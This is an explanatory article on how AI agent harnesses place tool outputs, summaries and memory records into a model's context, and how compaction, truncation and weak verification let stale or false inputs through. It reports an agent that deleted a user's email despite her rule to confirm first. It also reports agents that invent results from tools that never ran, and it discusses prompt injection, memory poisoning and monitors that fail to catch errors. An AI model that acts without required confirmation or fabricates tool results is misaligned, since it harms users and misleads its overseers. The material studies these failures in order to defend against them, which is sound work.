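# How AI agents admit tool outputs and memory records to their context, and what follows when these are not verified

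## How tool outputs and stored records reach the model

An AI agent is a language model that other software runs repeatedly on one task, with tools for searching the web, reading files or running programs. The model produces only text. The software carries out what the text requests and returns the result, also as text. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text in front of it to work from: instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier tool use and sometimes notes from previous sessions. If a search result is false or a file arrives incomplete, the model cannot check it against the outside world unless it uses a tool again, and an agent can take many steps based on a bad input before anybody notices.

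### Tokens, the context window and the loop

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes in these numbers and produces more, which the software turns back into text. PwC's *Context Window & Context Rot* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word.

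The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 words) for some of its Claude models and one million (roughly 750,000 words) for others. The window must hold all of the instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, every tool output (the text or data a tool sends back) and the reply the model is writing, including any reasoning that comes before it.

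The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and assembles its context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt and sends it to the model. The model answers with either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message without requesting another tool, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

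Codex resends the full history with every call because the service does not store the conversation between calls. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. To preserve this reuse, when the working directory changes mid-conversation, the harness adds a message with the new directory instead of editing the old one, as Bolin explains. A context can therefore contain both a statement and its correction, and the model has to infer which is current.

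### A trace of three steps

In an invented example, an agent at a furniture warehouse has two tools, one that looks up stock and one that looks up the van schedule. A manager asks whether 40 oak chairs can go to Leeds on Friday. The harness calls the model three times.

| Call | Text the model reads | Text the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instructions, the descriptions of the two tools, and "Can we send 40 oak chairs to Leeds on Friday?" | A request to run the stock tool for "oak chair" |
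| 2 | All of the text from call 1, then the model's own request, then `{"item": "oak chair", "count": 52}` | A request to run the schedule tool for Friday |
| 3 | All of the text from call 2, then the model's second request, then `{"destination": "Leeds", "room_for": 60}` | "Yes. We have 52 oak chairs, and Friday's van to Leeds has room for 60." |

Suppose the stock tool reads a copy of the database from Sunday night, and 30 chairs have left the building since. The true count is 22. The model's answer is wrong, even though it follows from the text the model read. That text did not include the date of the copy.

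Real tool outputs can be just as bare. OpenAI (2025) documents the format in which its gpt-oss models read conversations, using a weather lookup for San Francisco as the worked example. The tool returns two values, "sunny" (true) and "temperature" (20), with no unit, time of reading or weather station. The guide also tells developers to specify the arguments each tool accepts but to declare the type of every result as "any", so the model has no specification of what the tool should return.

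### The four points of admission

Admission is the step at which the harness places a tool output or a record in the context, or writes one to long-term memory, the store of records that stays outside the context window and remains available in later sessions. It happens at four points:

- a tool output enters the context;
- a summary replaces older history;
- a record goes into long-term memory;
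- a record comes back from long-term memory into the context.

A fixed rule in the harness, the model itself, or a separate model can determine which tool outputs and stored records enter the context. Most agents use more than one of these.

In the simplest design, the model chooses to call a tool, and the harness appends whatever the tool returns to the context. The model first reads the result when it is already there. In *Context engineering*, Anthropic's Isabella He (2026) gives the code for a research agent that works this way. Its file-reading tool returns a whole document of about 41,000 tokens, which "lands directly in the agent's context window". If the document does not exist, the same function returns a sentence that begins with "Error". Failure messages and data both arrive as text through the same channel, and the model must tell them apart.

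Other designs select material before it enters the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can use commands that print only the beginning or end of a large file, so the model's choice of command determines how much of the file enters the context. It also describes sub-agents, separate model runs that may each process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The main agent receives only what the sub-agent selected, which saves space but means that the main agent never reads the original.

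Compaction replaces an agent's conversation history with a summary. Usually a fixed rule determines when this happens, and a model then writes the summary, determining what it includes. Codex compacts once the conversation passes a set number of tokens, and the default trigger in Anthropic's service is 150,000 tokens, according to He.

Systems differ most in how they write to long-term memory. *Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier systems into those that run fixed memory operations at preset moments and those that use a specialised memory manager to decide what to store. The paper's own system leaves these decisions to the agent's model, which has tools for adding, updating and deleting records. Anthropic's memory tool also runs only when the model calls it.

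Even within one product, the rules for reading records back can differ from the rules for writing them. In Claude Code, the model writes its own notes, but according to Anthropic's documentation, a fixed rule loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into every session, regardless of topic. In Yu and colleagues' system, the model instead issues a query, and a similarity calculation selects the records closest to it in meaning.

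Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, put the memory part of this into a compact definition. An agent's memory system is a triple

M = (S, W, R)

where S is the persistent store, W is the write function, which maps the current context to an update of the store, and R is the retrieval function, which maps a query to a set of stored entries. Neither function takes the origin of an entry as a separate input, or its truth. This matches what the paper reports about current systems, which typically have no validation step between the decision to write and the store, and which retrieve entries without verifying where they came from. The two functions also feed each other. R puts records into the context, and W draws on the context, so a claim can leave the store, colour a new piece of text and go back in under different wording.

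### Admission, verification and adoption

An input's presence in the context does not mean that anyone checked it or that the agent relied on it. Verification is a check that an input has a stated property, such as correct format, known source, completeness or truth. Adoption is the agent's reliance on the input in what it later says or does. In the warehouse example, the harness admitted the count of 52, nobody verified it, and the model adopted it. If the model had asked for a fresh count before answering, the old figure would have been admitted but not adopted. Verification would not necessarily have caught the error, since the figure would have passed a check that it was a whole number.

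Agents contain many checks, so it matters which property each one tests. Anthropic explains that its service attaches a cryptographic signature to the blocks of reasoning that a Claude model writes before a tool call, and returns an error if a developer alters a block before sending it back. The signature establishes that the block is authentic, but not that the reasoning is good. Codex runs its shell commands in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. This limits what a command can do, but a command that stays within those limits can still print a false number.

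Adoption, unlike admission, varies a lot. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) fed agents corrupted tool results and measured how often the corruption appeared in the final answer. In one condition, the average was 68.0% for a search tool and 35.5% for a tool that runs code. The agents had received a corrupted result in all of these cases, so admission cannot explain the difference. People give agents tools to supply information the model lacks, so an agent must adopt some tool outputs to be useful. The paper therefore reports a separate rate for questions that the model answers correctly without a tool.

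### Labels are tokens too

Harnesses do label their inputs. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role, such as "developer" or "user", and Bolin writes that the role indicates how much weight the content should have. The gpt-oss format ranks system messages first, then developer, user and assistant messages, with tool outputs last. This ranking was built to settle conflicts between instructions, not to identify unreliable inputs. A tool output such as "52 oak chairs" is not an instruction, and its rank doesn't indicate whether the count is current. It gets the same label whether it comes from a well-kept database or a broken one.

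The model also receives the labels as tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark. In OpenAI's sample sequence, the digit 2 is token 17 and the end-of-message marker is token 200007. Training can teach a model to respond to the markers, but no separate mechanism makes it follow them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases, where the engine can keep commands and data strictly apart. In a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", and labelling some of the text as data imposes a distinction that the technology itself does not make.

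Source labels do have some effect on models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about a fictional person or thing and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the 13 favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. When the researchers printed the social media table twice, under the same account name, against a single government table, all 13 favoured the repeated claim. When they instead named two agreeing accounts above a single copy of the table, the models still favoured the government. Repeating the text influenced the models far more than naming a second source did. This is a problem for agents because one that reads the same file twice may well have two copies of it in its context. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and might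 do better if allowed to reason.

A passage's style can also outweigh its role label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a passage's role from a model's internal activations. They trained them on identical web text under different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. In a conversation about gardening, the wording of the model's own reasoning was enough for the classifiers to score it as reasoning without the correct label. These passages scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the whole conversation carried the "user" label.

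Models also don't reliably make up for weak labels by judging the content. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models on claims with impossible statistics, such as a survey of 2,400 customers with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. When reviewing that claim by itself, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But when such claims appeared in a workplace thread where four sources disagreed, the impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did, across three subject areas. Telling the models to check the numbers made several of them rely less on the impossible statistics, but also less on the valid ones.

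## How the token limit decides what enters and what is dropped

An agent's context fills up as the agent works. When a new tool output doesn't fit, the harness or the model has to leave something out. In most current systems, the choice depends on how large an item is, how long ago it arrived and what it costs to keep, and rarely on whether it is true.

### A worked budget

Take an invented agent with a context window of 200,000 tokens. Its instructions and tool descriptions use 25,000 of them. It has called its tools 25 times, and each output ran to 6,000 tokens, or about 4,500 words. That leaves

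200,000 − 25,000 − (25 × 6,000) = 25,000 tokens.

The agent now needs to read a log file of 60,000 tokens, which is too long to fit whole in the space left. The window must also hold the model's own messages and the reply it is about to write, so the shortage is greater than the sum suggests. The harness must either admit only part of the log or remove some of the older outputs. The shortage is the same even if the log is the only accurate record of a fault and the 25 outputs are search results that led nowhere.

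A larger window postpones the problem. One million tokens would hold about 162 such outputs, but some requests take hundreds of tool calls.

### What re-reading costs

Cost limits admission too. The harness sends the history again with every call, so the model reads the first output 25 times, the next one 24 times, and the last one once:

6,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 25) = 6,000 × 325 = 1,950,000 input tokens.

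The tools returned only 150,000 tokens. In general, with *n* outputs of *s* tokens each, the model reads a total of *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of tool output, so doubling the number of tool calls roughly quadruples that total. The instructions add another 650,000 tokens because the model reads them in all 26 calls.

Caching, in which the provider reuses earlier computation, makes most of this cheaper. In the example, the provider processes each output in full once, for a total of 150,000 tokens, and reads the other 1.8 million from the cache. If a cached token cost a tenth of the normal price, the outputs would cost as much as 330,000 uncached tokens. However, cached tokens still take up as much of the window as any others.

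Caching also makes deletion expensive. The cache is valid only up to the first change in the text, so if the harness removes an early output, the provider has to process everything after that point again. Anthropic's *Context editing* warns developers about this and describes a setting for the minimum number of tokens to remove at a time. If the service cannot remove that many, it removes nothing. A stale file can stay in the context because deleting it would cost more than keeping it. Anthropic also lists compaction among the actions that invalidate Claude Code's cache.

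### Cutting down an output before it enters

The simplest way to save space is truncation, in which the harness admits an output up to a fixed limit and drops the rest. For coding agents, Vercel, a cloud software company, recommends limits of 500 lines for reading a file, 50 matches for a text search and 5,000 characters for shell command output. For shell commands, the harness keeps the end of the output, where error messages often appear. Because truncation selects text by position, it can drop an important line in the middle of a long output.

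Vercel also recommends that the harness add a notice whenever it truncates something, so that the model can request the next part. For example, a search should return the total number of matches along with the first 50. Without such a notice, the first 500 lines of a long file look the same as a complete 500-line file, and the agent may answer as if it had read the whole file.

Vercel argues for limits at this stage because by the time the harness deletes a 5,000-token search result, the model has already read it, probably several times.

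Claude Code limits the size of outputs from tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to models. According to NUI Lab's *Claude Code token & thinking limits*, it warns at 10,000 tokens and allows at most 25,000, unless the user changes the setting. The maximum would be about two fifths of the log in the example.

Alternatively, the harness can save the full output to a file and admit only an excerpt. *Token Budgeting Strategies*, a third-party analysis of Claude Code, reports that when an output exceeds 50,000 characters, the harness writes it to disk and gives the model the file's location and a 2,000-byte preview. A separate limit covers the combined size of results that arrive together, since several moderate outputs can also fill the window.

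This loses nothing, because the model can open or search the file, but it must first have a reason to look. The 60,000-token log would be about 240,000 characters, so the preview would show less than 1% of it. If the log opens with routine startup messages and the fault comes two thirds of the way down, the preview contains no hint of it.

### Removing text that is already there

The harness can clear old tool outputs from the context. Anthropic's service offers this as an option. By default, it clears them when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps only the three most recent. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, has an equivalent component, *ClearToolUsesEdit*, with the same defaults.

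The agent in the example would cross this threshold after its 13th output, at 25,000 + 78,000 = 103,000 tokens. The service would then replace the ten oldest outputs with short placeholders, which brings the context down to a little over 43,000 tokens. The model's requests stay visible unless the developer chooses otherwise, so the model can still see what it asked for but not the answer. Developers can also exempt particular tools' outputs from removal.

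The documentation justifies clearing old results because they "are no longer needed once Claude has processed them". That is reasonable for a file the agent can open again, but less so if the model made a mistake in processing the result. Suppose the warehouse agent read a count of 52 chairs and wrote "25" in its next message. The model might notice the conflict while both numbers are in the context, but after clearing, only the 25 remains. The developer's software still has the full history and could compare the two, but the model would have to run the stock tool again to check the count.

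If the agent also has a memory tool, the service warns the model when space is running low, shortly before clearing begins, so that the model can save anything important to a long-term memory file.

Clearing goes by age. Filtering goes by subject matter, and somebody or something has to judge what is relevant. In AgeMem, the system by Yu and colleagues that leaves memory decisions to the agent's own model, the model has three operations for managing its context:

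- RETRIEVE brings stored records into the context.
- SUMMARY replaces a chosen stretch of the conversation with a shorter version.
- FILTER takes a description of unwanted material and removes every message whose similarity to that description exceeds a threshold.

The model learns when to use these operations in three-stage training episodes. In the first stage, it has a casual conversation that contains useful facts, some of which it may store in long-term memory. The training software then wipes the context, keeps the stored records, and sends the model distracting messages. In the last stage, the model gets a question that requires facts from the first conversation. Because that conversation is no longer in its context, the model must have stored those facts to answer from them.

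The reward arrives only after the final answer. To connect it with decisions made much earlier, the training method runs several attempts at the same task and gives every step in an attempt the same score:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the reward for the attempt, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across all attempts, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If an attempt earned a higher reward than average, the training reinforces all of its choices about what to store and what to drop. The reward is based on the quality of the answer and of the stored records, with penalties for redundant storage, excessive tool use and uncontrolled growth of the context.

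Yu and colleagues report that AgeMem outperformed other memory systems on five benchmarks. But the distracting messages in its training were deliberately unrelated to the final question, so they can teach a model to discard off-topic text but give it no practice at discarding text that is on topic and false.

### Why admitting everything does not work

Extra text can lower a model's accuracy even when the text is harmless and the window is far from full. Developers therefore have reason to select what enters the context even when the window is large enough to hold everything.

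In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested this with a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step the model received a record containing a short code, two whole numbers and a random string. It had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's replies stayed in its context. Serval ran the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B through the task 20 times on each of two machines, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

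Without any added text, the model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record. With this text added, the model got the count wrong in all 20 runs on both machines and rarely recovered. On one machine, 5,072 of the 8,000 replies had the wrong count.

The added block was short, raising the median prompt at step 100 from about 5,860 tokens to 6,668. Old blocks did not accumulate, because only the plain records entered the history. No prompt in the main experiments used more than 24,401 of the 40,960 available tokens.

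The model remained much more accurate on other parts of the task. On one of the machines, it got the code or the sum wrong in 0.77% of applicable steps without the block and 0.58% with it, a difference that could be chance. Somebody who checked only the sums would have thought the agent was working normally. For a real agent, the count might be the number of invoices processed or files left to convert.

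Useful text also hurt performance. Before each record, Serval listed the codes the model had already seen. This roughly halved the rate of mistakes in spotting duplicates, but the count again failed in all 20 runs, and it tended to fail sooner than with the irrelevant block, even though the list was shorter than the block. Repeating the task rules before each record instead was no better, and every run had a mistake in spotting duplicates within the first 25 steps.

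In a follow-up that kept the irrelevant block, placing an exact reminder of the current count before each record reduced the number of runs with counting errors from 15 of 20 to 0 of 20. The reminder came from software that always had the correct count. A harness can supply that for a simple counter, but not for most of what an agent needs to track.

The experiment tested only one small model on an artificial task, and stronger models may well keep count without difficulty. It also does not separate the effect of the added text's length from that of its content. On length alone, Serval cites Du and colleagues (2025), who found that performance fell even when the added material was blank space or tokens hidden from the model. Together, the results give developers good reason to leave text out even when there is room for it, but they don't show which text to omit.

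### Compaction

Compaction saves the most space of any of these methods and changes the text the most. In the version built into Anthropic's developer library, which Anthropic documents alongside clearing, it works as follows:

1. After each reply, the library adds up the tokens used.
2. If the total exceeds a threshold (100,000 by default), the library inserts a message asking the model to summarise the work so far.
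3. The model writes the summary.
4. The library deletes the whole history and puts the summary in its place.
5. The model continues from the summary.

Other systems differ mainly in the threshold and who sets it. For the version that runs on Anthropic's servers, the default is 150,000 tokens, which developers can lower to 50,000. OpenAI lets developers set the threshold, and its sample code uses 200,000. The UK AI Security Institute says Inspect, its software for testing models, compacts when the context reaches 90% of the window.

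In the library's worked example, an agent has analysed 52 files and its conversation is approaching 100,000 tokens. Compaction cuts it to 2,000 or 3,000. The summary gives test coverage as 67%, but the tool output behind that figure is gone, and nothing left in the context shows whether the model copied it correctly, whether it applied to the whole project or whether a later test contradicted it. According to the documentation, the model then works from the summary "as if it were the original conversation history".

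A summary is an unverified account of earlier events, but the agent uses it in the next context as if it were accurate. Developers can assign a faster or cheaper model to write the summary, so it may come from a weaker model than the one that did the work. In the worked example, the summary has the role "assistant", so a preference that the user stated in a user message remains only as the model's report of it.

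The instructions for writing the summary do little to prevent errors. In the server version, described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, the default prompt calls for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The library's prompt is more thorough, with headings for the user's constraints, the reasons for decisions, failed approaches and promises made to the user. Neither prompt includes an instruction to record where a fact came from or whether anyone checked it. A developer can add one by writing a custom prompt, which on the server replaces the default entirely.

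The library can also compact a conversation too early because it miscounts tokens. Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers and make several model calls of their own, and the library can count the text read in those calls as part of the conversation. In the documentation's example, it counts 334,400 tokens when the real context might be only 63,000, so it would discard history that fitted comfortably within the limit.

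Developers can read Anthropic's summaries, and Anthropic provides a tutorial on testing what information they keep. OpenAI's service returns the compacted history in encrypted form, which the documentation describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Some items from the old context may remain readable alongside it. Developers can check the rest only by asking the model questions and seeing whether the answers are right.

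How compaction is triggered also affects what is kept. Tools that the developer added during the conversation remain available if OpenAI's service compacts automatically, but the developer has to supply them again after requesting compaction with an explicit trigger.

Anthropic advises against using its library's compaction for tasks that need precise recall of early details or exact tracking of many variables. Before relying on it, a developer would need to know which details will matter later, and in a long task that is often hard to predict.

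### Losing a rule

Compaction can drop an instruction as easily as a fact. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that manages inboxes and calendars. She had told it to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting her email without asking. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

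Yue first tried the agent on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger, and according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she said the agent lost her instruction during compaction. If so, the test could not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox would not have filled the context.

The explanation is Yue's own, and she was not certain of it. When someone suggested that the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

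Tom's Hardware blames the position of the rule, which Yue had given in the ordinary chat, where compaction compresses it along with everything else. Position also matters in Claude Code, which, according to Anthropic, reloads most of what it loaded at the start of the session after compaction and re-reads up to five files. A rule in the project's main instruction file therefore comes back word for word, but, as the independent guide claudefa.st explains, a rule from the conversation comes back only as far as the summary includes it. A rule that applies to particular files stays out of the context until the agent next reads one of them.

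Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, systematically tested the effect of position. In the paper's example, an agent must not delete release files unless a certain verification succeeds. This rule can disappear from the context or be weakened, for example to an instruction to clean up files "when appropriate". Its wording can also stay the same while the thing it refers to changes, so that the rule protects the wrong object.

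Santos-Grueiro measures how crowded a context is by its "pressure", which is the amount of ordinary material divided by the room left for it after reserving space for instructions, tool descriptions, rules and the reply. In the example budget above, ignoring the space for the reply, the pressure is about 150,000 / 175,000 = 0.86 before the log arrives and 210,000 / 175,000 = 1.2 with the log.

The test used records of real agent runs. One set contained 1,672 points from 90 customer-service tasks at which a model was about to respond. Santos-Grueiro replayed these with the context managers of AutoGen, a framework for building agents. The other set contained 324 such points from five software-repair tasks performed by OpenHands, a coding agent. At each point, Santos-Grueiro calculated which parts of the history would reach the model at pressures from 0.5 to 3. The rule was either in a protected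 section of the context or in an early message of the task.

In the protected section, the rule survived at every pressure. In an early message, its fate depended on how the software fitted the history into the budget:

| Context manager | What happened to a rule in an early message |
|---|---|
| AutoGen, message buffer | Mostly lost at every pressure |
| AutoGen, token limit | Lost once pressure reached 0.75 |
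| AutoGen, beginning and end kept | Survived in 43% of cases at pressure 0.5 and in none at 3 |
| OpenHands, rolling removal | Survived at lower pressures, then lost |
| OpenHands, summary | Survived at lower pressures, then weakened |
| Either framework, no reduction | Survived, but the context could exceed the budget |

AutoGen's methods lost rules even at pressures below 1, when the whole history would still have fitted within the token limit. In a separate recording of an agent reviewing research files, at a pressure of only 1.013, truncation dropped a rule and a rolling summary attached one to the wrong object.

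These results don't show how often agents lose rules in practice. The highest pressure in the original runs was only 0.113, so Santos-Grueiro had to create the crowding artificially. Santos-Grueiro also added the rules, and the calculation used word counts instead of real token counts.

A missing rule does not always lead to a violation. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 further trials with five models, including cases where the rule was absent or damaged, and no model proposed a forbidden action. The final request in these trials did not call for one, so the result may not carry over to a task such as clearing out an inbox, where deletion is the obvious next step.

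The paper's remedy starts with the harness copying the exact rules into the context before every action. This is not enough if the rules do not fit in the space set aside for them. In 25 of 48 cases designed to test this, the harness copied the currently relevant rules but the agent continued with an incomplete set. Santos-Grueiro then added a check that all of the rules fit, with an instruction to stop if they do not. With this check, the harness stopped in those 25 cases and never continued with rules missing. Once stopped, the agent does no work until somebody shortens the rules or makes room. Santos-Grueiro also recommends separate software that tests each proposed action against the rules before the action runs, which works whether or not the model has read them.

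Training can help models remember their instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that remained aligned for longer. It gives no figures. Reloading the instructions would fix the problem only if they had dropped out of the context, and OpenAI does not say whether they had or were still there but had lost their influence.

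## What it means to verify a tool output

A developer who says that an agent verifies its tool outputs may mean that it checks them for any of six properties: correct format, known source, grounding, agreement with other sources, completeness or truth. Some of these checks take much more work than others, and an output can pass several of them and still be false.

### Six checks

| Property | What the check does | Usual cost | A case that passes and is still wrong |
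|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format | Tests the fields and data types against a schema, a description of what the data must look like | Ordinary code, no extra tokens | A valid temperature for the wrong city |
| Known source | Matches the text to a logged tool call or a signature | Ordinary code, plus tokens if the model must cite its sources | The supplier's own price list, with a typing error in it |
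| Grounding | Looks for the answer's names and numbers in the tool outputs | Ordinary code for exact matches, a model call for paraphrases | An accurate copy of a false stock count |
| Agreement | Compares the claim with a second source | At least one more call, and the tokens of its output | Two news sites that repeat one false agency report |
| Completeness | Compares what arrived with a list or count of what should exist | A few tokens for a total, or one more call | Twelve monthly files, of which March repeats February's figures |
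| Truth | Compares the claim with the original record or a new measurement | From one call to a person's visit | A fresh query to a register that a clerk filled in wrongly |

Unlike the other properties, grounding concerns what the agent writes. A statement is grounded if it can be traced to something in the agent's inputs, even if that input is false.

A statement can pass the check for truth in the last row and still be false, because software can't compare a sentence with the world directly. It compares the sentence with a record or measurement that somebody trusts, and the record or measurement can be wrong.

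### One exchange rate, six checks

In an invented example, a bookkeeper asks an agent to convert an invoice for €10,000 into pounds at today's rate. The currency tool returns `{"pair": "EUR/GBP", "rate": 0.84}`, and the agent answers £8,400. The rate comes from the right provider, but it is three weeks old. Today's rate is 0.87, so the answer should be £8,700.

The output passes a format check because the pair is two real currency codes and the rate is a positive number. Some systems also prevent the model from writing a tool request that does not fit the schema. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the benefit on BFCL, a benchmark of tool requests. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote every request in a valid format, and enforcing the schema did not change how many of their requests were correct. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing it raised the share of valid requests by 15.5 percentage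 points but the share of correct ones by only 5.5.

The rate also passes a source check, since the harness's log shows that it came from the provider. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the chosen tool, its arguments, its output and whatever later used that output. In *TRACER* (2026), a verifier model checks that each passage an agent cites comes from the tool call the agent named, with nothing invented or spliced in. An outdated rate can meet both standards if the agent quotes it accurately.

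For grounding, *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an exact rule:

for every e in ent(a), e is in out(τ)

Here *a* is the final answer, ent(*a*) is the set of identifiers, file paths and numbers in it, and out(τ) is the set of such items in the tool outputs. The rate of 0.84 passes. The sum of £8,400 fails because no tool returned that number, and the correct sum of £8,700 would fail for the same reason. A looser rule that allows multiplication would accept the incorrect £8,400. *AgentLTL* scores correctness separately from grounding.

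Whether a second source agrees with the first depends on where it gets its data. If another currency tool reads the same outdated copy, it also returns 0.84. If it has current data, it returns 0.87, and the mismatch reveals a problem but doesn't show which tool is right.

Asking several models has a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset and 42% on another, where chance would give about 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

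A completeness check detects a missing field only if the schema requires that field. The output has no date, so it passes if the schema requires only a pair and a rate, but fails if the schema also requires a date.

To check whether the answer is true, the harness can request the live rate from the provider instead of using a stored copy. This takes one call and returns 0.87. The old output was correct three weeks ago, but the agent is making a claim about today, so the check has to test that claim.

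Agents can instead reject data older than a set age, which takes less work. *Data Facts* (2026) tested agents on a dataset that changed periodically. Without an age limit, stale data led to a wrong decision in 37.6% of queries. With one, this fell to 8.8%, and the agents rejected no fresh data. The remaining errors came from data that had changed within the permitted period. The method needs a timestamp, which the currency tool did not supply.

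Models do not reliably judge whether a tool output is too old to rely on. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an agent should repeat a tool call after various delays, and compared their answers with what models did. Even with timestamps on every message, no model scored above 65%, where random guessing would score 50%. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) proposes that the harness instead record the source of each tool output and update the context when it detects a change in that source.

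### A valid request for the wrong thing

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested how much damage an error can do when it passes every format check. The agents used simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. In the main experiment, the harness intercepted the model's first tool request and changed one argument to a wrong but valid value, such as by replacing London with Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The tool then answered the altered request, and the agent continued with the result.

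Each altered run was paired with an unaltered run that used the same model, task and settings, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not explain the result. Ordinary code scored the runs. To count as correct, an agent had to call the right tools with the right arguments, make the right changes to any stored data, and report values that the correct tool outputs supported.

| Pairs | Number | Wrong without the alteration | Wrong with it |
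|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| At least one call ran in the altered run and none failed validation | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% |
| No tool ran in either run | 351 | 100% | 100% |

Across all pairs, 286 tasks went from correct to wrong and 47 went from wrong to correct, a net rise of 22 percentage points in the error rate. The 47 reflect variation between runs, which occurs even at the same settings.

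In the second row, 186 of the agents' 277 correct answers became wrong. This row shows most clearly what happens when a working tool receives a bad argument. But Gurram selected these pairs by what happened in the altered run, so they may differ from the other pairs in other ways, and Gurram treats the figure as descriptive.

The third row pulls the overall average down. Without its 351 pairs, the average rise would be about 33 points. These tasks required a tool, so an agent that called none was wrong with or without the alteration. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and its error rate rose by only 0.6 points. This small rise doesn't show that the model is robust, because it rarely made a request that could be altered.

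It was rare for an agent to notice the problem and repeat the call correctly. In 157 of the 286 newly wrong tasks, the agent never made the call with the right argument. The scoring fails such a run even if the final answer is right, but in 135 of the 157 the answer also contained values that the correct output did not support.

Gurram also tested a monitor that stops an agent after its second format or tool error. It stopped 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without the alteration, so it could not distinguish the two. Gurram suggests checking the executed arguments against the user's request, which would catch a change from London to Manchester.

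The measured error rate also depends on the scoring method. The benchmark's reference answers were mostly descriptions without correct values, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". When three language models judged the same pairs against these descriptions, the error rate appeared to rise by only 2.5 points. The judges could check whether an answer was about the right subject, but not whether its temperature was correct.

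The seven models in the paired test are several generations old, and the harness did not give them their tools' schemas. Newer models in a better harness may catch more of these errors. Format validation would still accept the altered arguments.

### Results from tools that never ran

Some of Gurram's agents reported tool results without running a tool. An agent might describe the weather or confirm an appointment with no tool output in its context. Across 13 models, the rate of fabrication ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum figures, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

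No tool ran in 469 of the altered runs with proprietary models, largely because of how the harness handled replies. It let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and if both were present, it accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs, and in those the model answered with the data it expected the tool to return.

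The harness can prevent much of this by stopping the model's reply as soon as a tool request is finished, or by rejecting an answer given before the requested tool has run. Switching to the model's built-in format for tool calls also raised the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-14B called tools, from 61% in Gurram's harness to 93.5%.

Gurram's grounding check, which withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool output, worked badly. With GPT-4o-mini it withheld 62 answers, but only 24% of those tasks had gone wrong in matching runs without the monitor, compared with 56% of all tasks. These percentages are rough because they come from a crude text-matching score. One cause of the poor result was that the check counted list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported values. The whole monitor took about 7 millionths of a second per run, against 3.6 seconds for the model, so trying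 such a check adds almost no running time. When no tool has run, the check has no output to compare with the answer.

### Asking the model to check its own work

An agent that rereads its answer usually has the same information as when it wrote it. If asked whether £8,400 is right, the agent can repeat the multiplication, but nothing in its context shows that the rate is out of date. It may also repeat any misunderstanding that led to the answer.

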